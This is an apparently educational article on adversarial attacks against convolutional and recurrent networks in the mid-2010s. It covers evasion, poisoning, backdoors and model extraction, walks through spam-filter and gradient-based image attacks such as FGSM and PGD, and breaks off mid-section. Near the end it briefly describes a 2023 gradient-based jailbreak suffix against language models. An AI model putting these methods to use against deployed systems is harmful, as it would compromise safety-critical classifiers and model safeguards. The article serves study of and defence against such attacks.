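# Security risks of convolutional and recurrent neural networks in image and language tasks in the mid-2010s

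## Convolutional and recurrent networks, and the vocabulary of attacks on them

In the mid-2010s, convolutional neural networks were the standard machine-learning models for images, and recurrent neural networks were the standard models for text and speech. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned on examples during training until most of its outputs are correct. Between late 2013 and early 2018, researchers found most of the basic ways to attack such networks. An attacker could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Other attacks corrupted the training examples, copied a model by sending it queries, or recovered private records from it. The study of such attacks and defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. The field is older than these deep networks, and Biggio and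 Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date its first work to 2004, when the targets were spam filters.

### What a classifier computes

Most of the early attacks targeted classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers (for a greyscale image, one brightness value per pixel) that passes through a stack of layers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the outputs of layer i as a(i) = φ(w(i)·a(i−1) + b(i)). The layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function φ. By 2016 the most common φ was max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

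The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability. A small change in the input usually shifts the probabilities slightly without changing the label, so an attacker who receives probabilities learns more from each query than one who receives only the label.

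Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.67 gives a loss of 0.40, and a probability of 0.09 gives a loss of 2.41. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, working from the last layer back to the first by the chain rule. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats both steps over many batches of examples.

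Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, that the standard theory of learning guarantees only a low average loss, and only on inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. A classifier could therefore be right on every input that is at all likely to occur and wrong across large regions of the input space where natural inputs almost never fall. They trace most attacks to a mismatch that the attacker creates between the training data and the data the model later receives.

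### Convolutional layers and AlexNet

A layer of 40,000 units, each with its own weight for every pixel of a 200 × 200 image, needs 1.6 billion weights. A convolutional layer needs far fewer because it uses a filter, a small grid of weights that slides over the image. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixels under it by the same weights and adds up the products. In an example from University of British Columbia lecture slides, one 10 × 10 filter covers a 200 × 200 image with 100 parameters, and twenty filters, each with its own map of outputs, need 2,000. Sharing weights in this way assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting everywhere.

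*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, the network that made this design standard. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where the task was to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters of size 11 × 11 × 3, which move across the image four pixels at a time. Four more convolutional layers follow. After three of the five, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Three fully connected layers come last, and the final one gives the 1,000 scores for the softmax. The network has about 60 million parameters, most of them in the first fully connected layer.

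Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained their network on 1.2 million labelled images. Roughly 90 passes through the set took five to six days on two graphics processors. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct class was not among the model's five most probable ones. By that measure, a single network erred on 18.2% of images, and averaging the predictions of seven networks lowered this to 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry.

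Convolutional networks learn their filters during training. In AlexNet, the first-layer filters came to respond to edges at particular angles and to blobs of colour. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the lowest layers come to detect edges, colours and textures, and later layers build more complex features out of them. Because low-level filters of this kind are useful for many image tasks, developers often downloaded a trained network and retrained only its last few layers for their own task. This practice, called transfer learning, saved weeks of computation but meant relying on weights that a stranger had trained.

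### Recurrent networks, embeddings and the LSTM

Sentences vary in length, and the meaning of a word depends on the words before it. A recurrent network handles both by processing a sequence one step at a time and carrying a state forward, so that h(t) = φ(h(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) is the input at step t and h(t−1) is the state from the previous step. The weights inside φ are the same at every step. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple version that multiplies the current input by one weight and the previous state by another, adds a constant and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the result between −1 and 1.

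Words must be converted to numbers before a network can process them. The film-review classifier in the same paper uses a dictionary of 10,000 frequent words, plus a single entry for all others, and represents each word by a list of 128 coordinates, called a word embedding. A review of 71 words, about the average length, enters the network as a table of 71 rows and 128 columns. The network labelled all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews correctly but only 78% of the 500 test reviews. This is a clear case of overfitting, in which a model performs much better on its training examples than on new ones.

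Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. The derivative that links an early word to the final loss is a product with one factor per step. If each factor is about 0.5, twenty steps shrink the product to roughly a millionth, while factors above one can make it explode. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network eases this problem with a memory cell controlled by three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 computed at each step from the current input and the previous state. The first gate sets how much old cell content to keep and the second how much new content to add, so the cell content is c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t), where g(t) is the new content. The third sets how much of the cell passes into the state h(t). When f(t) stays near 1, information and derivatives can both persist over many steps.

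### The gradient with respect to the input

The chain rule applies to both weights and inputs, since both are numbers that enter the calculation. The backward pass that computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights can therefore compute it with respect to the inputs with little extra computation. Most of the attacks on trained networks depend on this ability to compute input derivatives.

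Suppose a classifier must label a four-pixel image, with values (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), as either "stop sign" or "speed limit". Its stop-sign score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄, and its speed-limit score is always 0. For this image the stop-sign score is 0.4, so softmax gives "stop sign", the correct label, a probability of 0.60. The derivatives of the loss are about (−0.20, −0.16, −0.12, −0.24) with respect to the four weights and about (−1.20, 0.80, −0.40, 0.40) with respect to the four pixels.

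Training keeps the image fixed and uses the first list to raise each weight slightly, which lowers the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the second list to change the pixels so that the loss rises. The largest entry in the second list belongs to the first pixel, and its negative sign means that darkening this pixel raises the loss most. Lowering the pixel from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the stop-sign score to −0.2 and changes the label to "speed limit".

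For AlexNet, the same backward pass yields 150,528 derivatives, one for each input number. Unlike the toy classifier, a real network is not linear, so the derivatives are accurate only for very small changes. Careful attacks therefore take many short steps and recompute the derivatives after each one. The quickest attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes all pixels at once in a single step.

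The chain rule applies to recurrent networks as before once the loop from each state to the next is unrolled into a chain of copies, one per time step. In their work on recurrent networks, Papernot and colleagues stress a further difficulty with text. The derivatives refer to the coordinates of the embedding, and a point close to a word's coordinates generally doesn't correspond to any word. An attacker therefore has to replace whole words and can't make small changes like darkening a pixel by 1%.

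### Where the networks were in use by 2016

Both kinds of network were already in use outside the laboratory by then. Gu and colleagues mention convolutional models that identified plant and animal species and others that drove cars. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also list drones, malware detection and voice command recognition as security-critical uses.

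Translation moved to recurrent networks in the same year. Google's new system was a deep LSTM, with eight layers to encode the source sentence and eight to produce the translation, according to *Translation, Sentiment and Voices* (2019). *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that, in comparisons by human raters, the new system made roughly 60% fewer translation errors than the company's earlier production system on several popular language pairs. Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016) measured words per second in *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* and concluded that neural translation was already fast enough to go into production.

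Companies had also begun to sell predictions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload data, trained a model on it and answered queries over the web. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that Google and BigML let a model's owner charge other users, and that Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. All four services returned precise confidence values along with the label. Microsoft supported neural networks, but BigML offered only simpler methods, logistic regression and decision trees.

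An attacker's potential gain depended on how the system used the model's output. In a car, a camera records a sign, software turns the recording into pixels, the model outputs "stop sign" and the car brakes. An attacker who changes the sign or the pixels may get the car to accelerate. An attacker who gets a malicious program past a malware detector has defeated the detector's purpose. Tramèr and colleagues give three motives for stealing a model: avoiding query fees, learning about its private training data, and finding ways to evade it.

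### Goal, knowledge and capability

Security researchers describe an attack by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli formalized this scheme for machine learning, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) still classifies attacks on predictive models by similar criteria.

An attack can aim to violate integrity, availability or privacy. An integrity attack makes the model produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker while the system otherwise runs as normal. An availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model itself. Integrity and availability attacks are hard to separate in practice because they can use much the same method. For example, an image that makes one car misjudge a sign violates integrity, while a similar image that stops every car on a motorway violates availability.

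Integrity attacks are also divided into targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong class, and untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner use the terms this way, as is common in work on deep networks. Biggio and Roli object because older security research used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

An attacker may know everything about a model or very little. Biggio and Roli list four things that an attacker might know: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four, or at least enough to compute gradients. This assumption gives a worst-case test of a model, and it is sometimes realistic. Companies shipped compressed models inside smartphone apps, and Papernot and colleagues note in their survey that a skilled user might recover the weights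 from these apps. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

Many attackers who lack the target's weights train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. They collect similar data, which they may use the target to label, and compute gradients on the surrogate. The method depends on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker has some knowledge of the target. Someone attacking an animal image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

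An attacker's capability depends mainly on when they can intervene. Some attackers can change only the inputs to a trained model, while others can tamper with the training data or, if they train the model for a customer, with the entire training process. The application also limits what an attacker can change, since disguised malware, for example, must still run.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Goal | What it requires |
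|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input after training so that the model gets it wrong | Integrity | Control of the input, plus the weights, a surrogate or query access |
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data to change what the model learns | Integrity or availability | Control of some training data |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that a pattern in the input, the trigger, sets off | Integrity | Influence over training, and later over the input |
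| Model extraction | Reconstructs the model, or a close copy, from its answers | Privacy of the model | Query access |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs typical or sensitive inputs from the model's outputs | Privacy of the data | Query access; the weights often help |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | Privacy of the data | Query access and the record in question |

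Evasion and backdoor attacks can look alike, since either may use a sticker on a stop sign. In an evasion attack, the attacker has not tampered with the model and has to search for a sticker that exploits its mistakes. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the sticker first and trains the model to respond to it. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data. Ordinary poisoning may lower a model's accuracy enough for the owner to notice, but a good backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs intact.

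### Measuring a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input changed on purpose so that a model makes a mistake a person would not. The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original, and the definition is meaningful only if the perturbation is small. Researchers of the period measured its size with three norms. As Carlini and Wagner define them, L0 is the number of pixels changed, L2 is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

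The four-pixel image shows how they differ. The first attack above lowered only one pixel, by 0.2. A second attack could change all four pixels by 0.1, each in the direction that lowers the stop-sign score, to give (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7). The score then falls to −0.3, and the label flips again.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

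The two attacks are equally large in L2, but the first is much smaller in L0 and the second is much smaller in L-infinity. A claim that a network resists perturbations up to some size therefore means little without a stated norm. For text, the natural counterpart of L0 is the number of words changed.

Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three distance metrics perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Earlier results from AlexNet had hinted at this problem for L2. Krizhevsky and colleagues looked up the training images that the network's last hidden layer represented most similarly to a test photograph. These images showed the same kind of subject, such as an elephant or a dog, in a variety of poses, but most were far from the test photograph in pixel-level L2 distance.

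## The order in which the attacks were studied

Researchers attacked spam filters, which are text classifiers, almost a decade before they attacked deep image networks. Spammers were already defeating these filters by breaking up suspicious words with punctuation and adding innocent words to their messages.

### Spam filters, 2004 to 2006

Many of these filters were linear. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of a message's words and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. In an example from a 2025 lecture by Biggio, a stock tip scores +6 because it contains "start" (+2) and four other words worth +1 each, including "bang". Misspelling "start" and "bang" removes 3 points, and adding "campus" (−4) brings the total to −1, which is below the threshold of 0, so the message gets through.

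At a conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a spam filter called POPFile, showed how to automatically find words that help spam get past a filter. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself one message 10,000 times with different random words added. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which words helped.

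Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried an easier attack that needed no feedback from the filter. They added common English words to a short spam message, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate. It accepted none when the 100 words came from a full dictionary. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version of both attacks.

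Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a mathematical game. The attacker knows the filter completely, and each change to a message has a cost. The attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the message's score to the filter's threshold. The exact solution is hard to compute in general, but rounding the scores allows an efficient approximation. The attacker makes the changes only if they cost less than the message will earn, since a heavily altered message may no longer sell anything. The researchers then designed a filter that anticipates this strategy.

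Lowd and Meek (2005) objected in *Adversarial Learning* that a spammer rarely has complete knowledge of a filter. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and observe which ones the filter blocks. The attack starts from a legitimate message that gets through and brings it closer to the spam the attacker wants to send. At each step it undoes one difference between the two, or replaces two differences with one, and keeps the result only if the message still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message never needs more than twice the minimum number of word changes.

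The attack was tested on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the number of changes was within 17% of the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. The attack failed at the outset in 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other because it could not find a single word that affected the label.

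In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues published a general classification of attacks on both the training data and the finished model. Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks to the same year. In one attack soon after, Blaine Nelson and colleagues put ordinary words into spam that a filter would later learn from, causing the filter to block legitimate mail. Attacks that poisoned support vector machines followed in 2012.

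### Gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers

An attacker can tell from the weights of a linear filter which words to change. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, and some researchers hoped that this would make evasion difficult. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested the idea in 2013 on a detector of malicious PDF files. Their detector was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. An SVM can be linear or use a kernel function to draw a curved boundary.

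The most aggressive attack they could devise succeeded for 50% of malicious files against the linear version, but for only 0.025% against a nonlinear version with an RBF kernel. They concluded that "the robustness of the RBF classifier must be rooted in its nonlinear transformation". Biggio and Roli explain that this was wrong because the attack was in effect designed for linear classifiers, so its failure gave no evidence of how well an attack designed for the nonlinear version would work.

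Šrndić and Laskov were themselves among the authors of the paper that overturned this conclusion, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, presented in Prague that September. The paper treats evasion as an optimization problem. If g(x) is the classifier's score for an input x, with positive scores meaning "malicious", the attacker wants to

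minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where x₀ is the original malicious input, d is a measure of distance and d_max is the largest change allowed. The attack follows the input gradient in small steps that lower the score. If a step exceeds the limit, the attack moves the input back to the nearest allowed point, and it repeats the procedure until the score stops falling. It does not stop as soon as the label changes, because the defender could catch a borderline input by adjusting the threshold slightly.

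Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on MNIST, a public collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They changed a "3" until the classifier labelled it "7". They limited the total change to the equivalent of turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The classifier reliably mislabelled the altered digit, although it barely resembled a 7.

Biggio and Roli later described these digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms. According to the 2013 paper, however, the target was an SVM with a linear kernel. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) also used a linear SVM when they repeated the example in *AdversariaLib*. The nonlinear targets in the 2013 paper were detectors of malicious PDF files.

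The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing a keyword could break the file but adding one was easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. An SVM with an RBF kernel resisted better, but it also failed more often as the attack added more keywords.

Neural networks with a single hidden layer at first seemed much more robust, largely because the attack failed to get started. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the attack no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files, which let the attack cross the flat regions.

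The paper also tested an attacker who had neither the target's weights nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 files, had the target label them and trained a surrogate of the same type on the results. Without the added term, files made to evade the surrogate evaded the target only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of the target.

### The dispute over who was first

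Many papers on deep networks date the study of adversarial examples to 2014, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) appeared at a conference. The paper had circulated as a preprint since December 2013. Biggio and Roli call this starting date the main misconception about the field. They point to earlier work on spam, a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments, and a security workshop series that reached its tenth edition in 2017. They also argue that researchers on deep networks rediscovered several older techniques, including surrogate models and iterative attacks that stay within a fixed distance of the original input.

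The record supports Biggio and Roli on the age of the field and on the order of the two gradient attacks, since the Prague conference took place more than two months before the preprint. It also supports treating the later work as a separate discovery. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what a network's units represent and how smoothly its output varies with its input, and none of the 13 works they cite is about security. Biggio and Roli themselves describe the two findings as parallel and accept that they started from different premises.

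Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. For every image they tried, including photographs classified by AlexNet, they found a change that was hard to see. Spammers and malware authors don't need invisible changes, and nothing in the earlier work implied that an accurate image classifier would fail on images so close to ordinary photographs. Szegedy and colleagues also altered MNIST digits to fool networks with hidden layers. The Prague digits targeted a linear model, so the later digits have the better claim to be the first used against nonlinear models.

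The disagreement is partly about the purpose of adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli regard the smallest successful change as a measure of a model's sensitivity rather than its security, because a real attacker would change the input as much as they could to make the error as certain as possible. In their view, the 2013 evasion paper formulated the problem better for security, although attacks using invisible changes attracted far more attention.

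### When each attack reached the two kinds of network

The first prominent evasion attack on a recurrent network came in 2016, when Papernot and colleagues attacked their film-review classifier, a little over two years after the attack on AlexNet. Researchers studied the other types of attack in a different order. The table gives the year the first prominent example became public, and a dash marks a combination with no widely known attack by early 2018.

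| Attack | Simpler models | Convolutional networks | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 2004 (spam filters) | 2013 | 2016 |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 2013 (PDF malware detectors) | 2016 | 2018 |
| Evasion with physical objects | Before 2004 (fake fingerprints) | 2016 | — |
| Model extraction | 2005 (linear classifiers) | 2016 (fully connected networks only) | — |
| Poisoning | 2006 (malware signatures) | 2017 | — |
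| Backdoor | — | 2017 | — |
| Model inversion | 2014 (drug dosing) | 2015 (fully connected networks only) | — |
| Membership inference | — | 2016 | — |
| Unintended memorization | — | — | 2018 |

Two entries in the middle column are approximate because the first neural networks that researchers copied or inverted had no convolutional layers. If such networks count, transfer also has an earlier date, because Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated it in 2013 between fully connected digit classifiers. Memorization is the only attack in the table that researchers first studied in recurrent networks.

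### Why evasion of image networks came first

Text classifiers were the first targets, with attacks on spam filters in 2004. Any explanation for the later lag in studying attacks on recurrent networks must therefore also fit the spam filter attacks.

One possible reason that attacks on images were studied before attacks on text is that pixel values are continuous, whereas a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that with continuous features, an attacker can estimate every weight of a linear classifier in a manageable number of queries by changing one value at a time until the label flips. They also proved that with yes-or-no features, even determining whether a given feature ever affects the label is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. But their spam attack worked without this information. Biggio and colleagues also handled whole-number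 keyword counts by choosing the permitted change that best matched the direction of the gradient. Discrete inputs therefore made attacks harder without preventing them. Sound is also continuous, yet Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack on speech recognition dates only from 2018.

The availability of public data explains the order less well. Any researcher could use MNIST and ImageNet, while Wittel and Wu complained that few collections of legitimate email were public. But research on spam went ahead despite the shortage, and labelled film reviews were available long before 2016.

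The ease of measuring an attack's success fits the dates better. If every pixel of a dog photograph changes by a tiny amount, the picture still shows a dog, so a researcher can count the classifier's errors without asking anyone to look at the images. Changing one word in a film review may reverse the reviewer's opinion, in which case the classifier's new label is correct and the attack has failed. Spam and malware largely avoid this problem, because a message with extra words still advertises its product and a PDF with extra keywords still carries its malicious code. This would explain why attacks on text came early for spam filters and late for recurrent networks.

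The popularity of the targets probably also mattered. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and researchers had attacked it by the end of 2013, whereas Google switched its translation service to recurrent networks only in 2016. The dates alone don't show how much of the order was due to popularity and how much to the difficulty of measuring an attack's success. Chance also played a part, since researchers discovered the weakness in image networks during a project on interpreting them.

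### What it means for one attack to foreshadow another

Claims that an early attack foreshadowed a later one can refer to three relationships:

- **Method reused.** The later researchers took over the earlier procedure, and citations, code or an explicit adaptation show it.
- **Same kind of attacker.** The attackers have similar goals, knowledge and capabilities, but the method is different or arose independently.
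- **Resemblance only.** The results look alike, but there is no evidence of borrowing and the attackers' situations differ.

Šrndić and Laskov clearly reused the gradient attack from the Prague paper in 2014, when they applied it to PDF malware detectors and found that nonlinear ones were vulnerable after all. The surrogate attacks on deep networks from 2016 onwards involve the same kind of attacker as the surrogate experiment of 2013. If Biggio and Roli are right that the later researchers rediscovered the idea independently, this is the only link. The AlexNet attack uses similar mathematics to the attack in the Prague paper, but the connection is only a resemblance, because the AlexNet work cited no security research and was not conceived with an attacker in mind.

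The same distinctions apply to later systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had taught it to post racist messages. Biggio and Roli count this as poisoning. Like the spammers who corrupted filters, the users could supply the data the system learned from, and they did not need the earlier researchers' methods to do so. In his 2025 lecture, Biggio also places a 2023 attack on language models in this history. That attack uses gradients to choose text that, when added to a harmful request, leads the model to comply. The use of gradients is by itself only a resemblance to the work of 2013. To show reuse, one would have to trace where the procedure for choosing the words came from.

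## How small changes to an image fool a convolutional classifier

After the first attack on AlexNet in 2013, researchers spent three years developing faster and more precise ways to alter an image. The main algorithms all use the input gradient, but they differ in which norm of the change they keep small, how long they take and whether the attacker can choose which wrong label the classifier gives.

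### The definition, and an example with three pixels

Let x be an image whose values all lie between 0 and 1, and let C(x) be the classifier's label for it, which is correct. An adversarial example is an altered image x + r that meets three conditions:

- The perturbation r is small, so ‖r‖ ≤ ε in a stated norm.
- The result is a valid image, so every value of x + r lies between 0 and 1.
- The label is wrong: C(x + r) ≠ C(x) for an untargeted attack, or C(x + r) = t for a targeted attack on class t.

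Some algorithms fix the limit ε and raise the loss as far as they can within it. Others set no limit and look for the smallest r that changes the label.

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attack must still work after its pixel values are rounded. Carlini and Wagner point out that most earlier research ignored rounding. Rounding made little difference while attacks changed pixels by 10%, but it can undo a change of one or two brightness levels.

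A linear classifier for three-pixel images shows how the choice of norm affects the attack. With weights (2, −1, 1) and bias −0.5, its score is 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, and the score's sign determines the label. The image (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so an attacker must lower the score by more than 0.5 to flip the label.

If the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the best attack lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second, each by ε. This lowers the score by (2 + 1 + 1)ε = 4ε, so the label flips once ε exceeds 0.5/4 = 0.125.

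To flip the label with the shortest straight-line distance, the attacker moves each pixel against its weight, in proportion to the weight's size. The score falls by √6 ≈ 2.449 for each unit of distance, so the label flips beyond 0.5/2.449 ≈ 0.204.

An attacker who may change only one pixel should choose the first, which has the largest weight, and lower it by more than 0.5/2 = 0.25. The second pixel alone would have to change by twice as much. Changing only the third pixel can't flip the label, because its value would have to fall to −0.3.

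| What the attacker minimizes | Perturbation that brings the score to 0 | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.125, +0.125, −0.125) | 3 | 0.217 | 0.125 |
| L2 | (−0.167, +0.083, −0.083) | 3 | 0.204 | 0.167 |
| L0 | (−0.25, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### The first search for the smallest change

A deep network's score is not a straight-line function of the pixels, so no such formula gives the smallest change. Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by minimizing

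c·|r| + loss(x + r, t), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the target class t becomes more probable. The constant c sets the balance between them. The attack uses box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimization method that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps each pixel within its permitted range. It repeats the minimization for different values of c to find the image closest to the original that the classifier labels t. The paper describes this as a search for the smallest c that works. In this formula, it should be the largest, because a higher c penalizes the change more heavily.

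In the paper's best-known illustration, AlexNet labels a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065, which is less than two brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The researchers picked the published examples at random rather than choosing the most successful ones.

The drawback was speed. In later tests on a laptop, the method took more than 50 seconds to alter one small colour photograph.

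### One gradient step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J(x, y) is the loss for the correct label y, and ∇ₓ denotes its derivatives with respect to the pixels. The sign function turns positive derivatives into +1 and negative ones into −1, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the three-pixel classifier, this is the L-infinity attack in the table. For a deep network it is only an approximation, since the gradient changes as the image moves away from x. The method came from a theory that deep networks behave almost linearly. It was meant to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use in training, and each example requires a single backward pass.

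On MNIST digits, the researchers attacked a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Such a network misclassified about 1% of ordinary digits. With ε = 0.25, it misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of altered images at ε = 0.1.

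Some of these perturbations were visible. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. Goodfellow and his co-authors defend it by arguing that each MNIST pixel essentially means "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digits. Their most famous example is much subtler. They altered a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, and GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest, labelled it a gibbon. The change corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. But the panda is a single example, and the paper gives no error rate for GoogLeNet.

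Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested the method on Inception v3, a later Google network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Changing each pixel by 2 on the 0 to 255 scale halved the share of images for which the network's top label was correct. Larger changes reduced accuracy little further until they passed 32. Accuracy came close to zero only at 128, where people could no longer recognize the images either.

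Kurakin and his co-authors, who wanted to know whether printed adversarial images would still work, also tried many small steps:

x_(N+1) = Clip{x_N + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_N, y))}

With α set to 1, each step moved a pixel by one brightness level. Clipping pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. At ε = 16, the attack took 20 steps and so needed 20 backward passes. It fooled the network more often than the single-step attack at every ε below 48, and it left the content of the image intact.

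Neither version lets the attacker choose the label, so an attack on ImageNet can succeed merely by making the network confuse two similar classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two wolf-like breeds that a network might confuse with little help. Kurakin and his co-authors therefore added a targeted version that aims for the class the network rates least likely, so a dog may be classified as an aeroplane. This version computes the loss for the target class and reduces it by subtracting the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that more than 99% of images altered this way were misclassified.

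Researchers now usually call the iterated attack projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with pointing out that the attack is the L-infinity form of this standard optimization method. The 2013 evasion attack on digits and PDF files had the same structure.

### Changing only a few pixels

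Sign-based attacks change almost every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed an attack that changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount. They expected this approach to suit inputs such as malware, where an attacker can't adjust every feature.

The attack computes the derivative of each class's output with respect to each pixel. For ten digit classes and 784 pixels, this produces a table of 7,840 numbers. From the table it builds a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much brightening it would help:

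S(i) = a · |b| if a > 0 and b < 0, and otherwise 0,

where a is the derivative of the target class's output and b is the sum of the derivatives of all the others. A high score means that brightening the pixel raises the target class and lowers the rest.

Few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so the attack scores pairs of pixels. In the paper's example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each scores zero alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a score of about 26.6. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. It stops when the network gives the target label or when it has changed 14.5% of the pixels.

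The researchers ran the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network for recognizing digits. They used 30,000 images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong digits. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.1% succeeded. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

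They also showed digits to 349 people recruited online. Participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Above that level, the figure fell to 71%. The paper concludes that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the experiment measured only whether they could still read the digits, and white specks on a black background are easy to see.

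The search over pairs also limits the attack to small images. Carlini and Wagner calculated that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations on a 299 × 299 colour image, and they counted the method as failing on ImageNet.

### Estimating the distance to the nearest wrong label

DeepFool is an untargeted attack whose main purpose is measurement. Its inventors, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to know how far an ordinary image lies from the nearest point with a different label. For a linear classifier with score f(x) and weights w, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is

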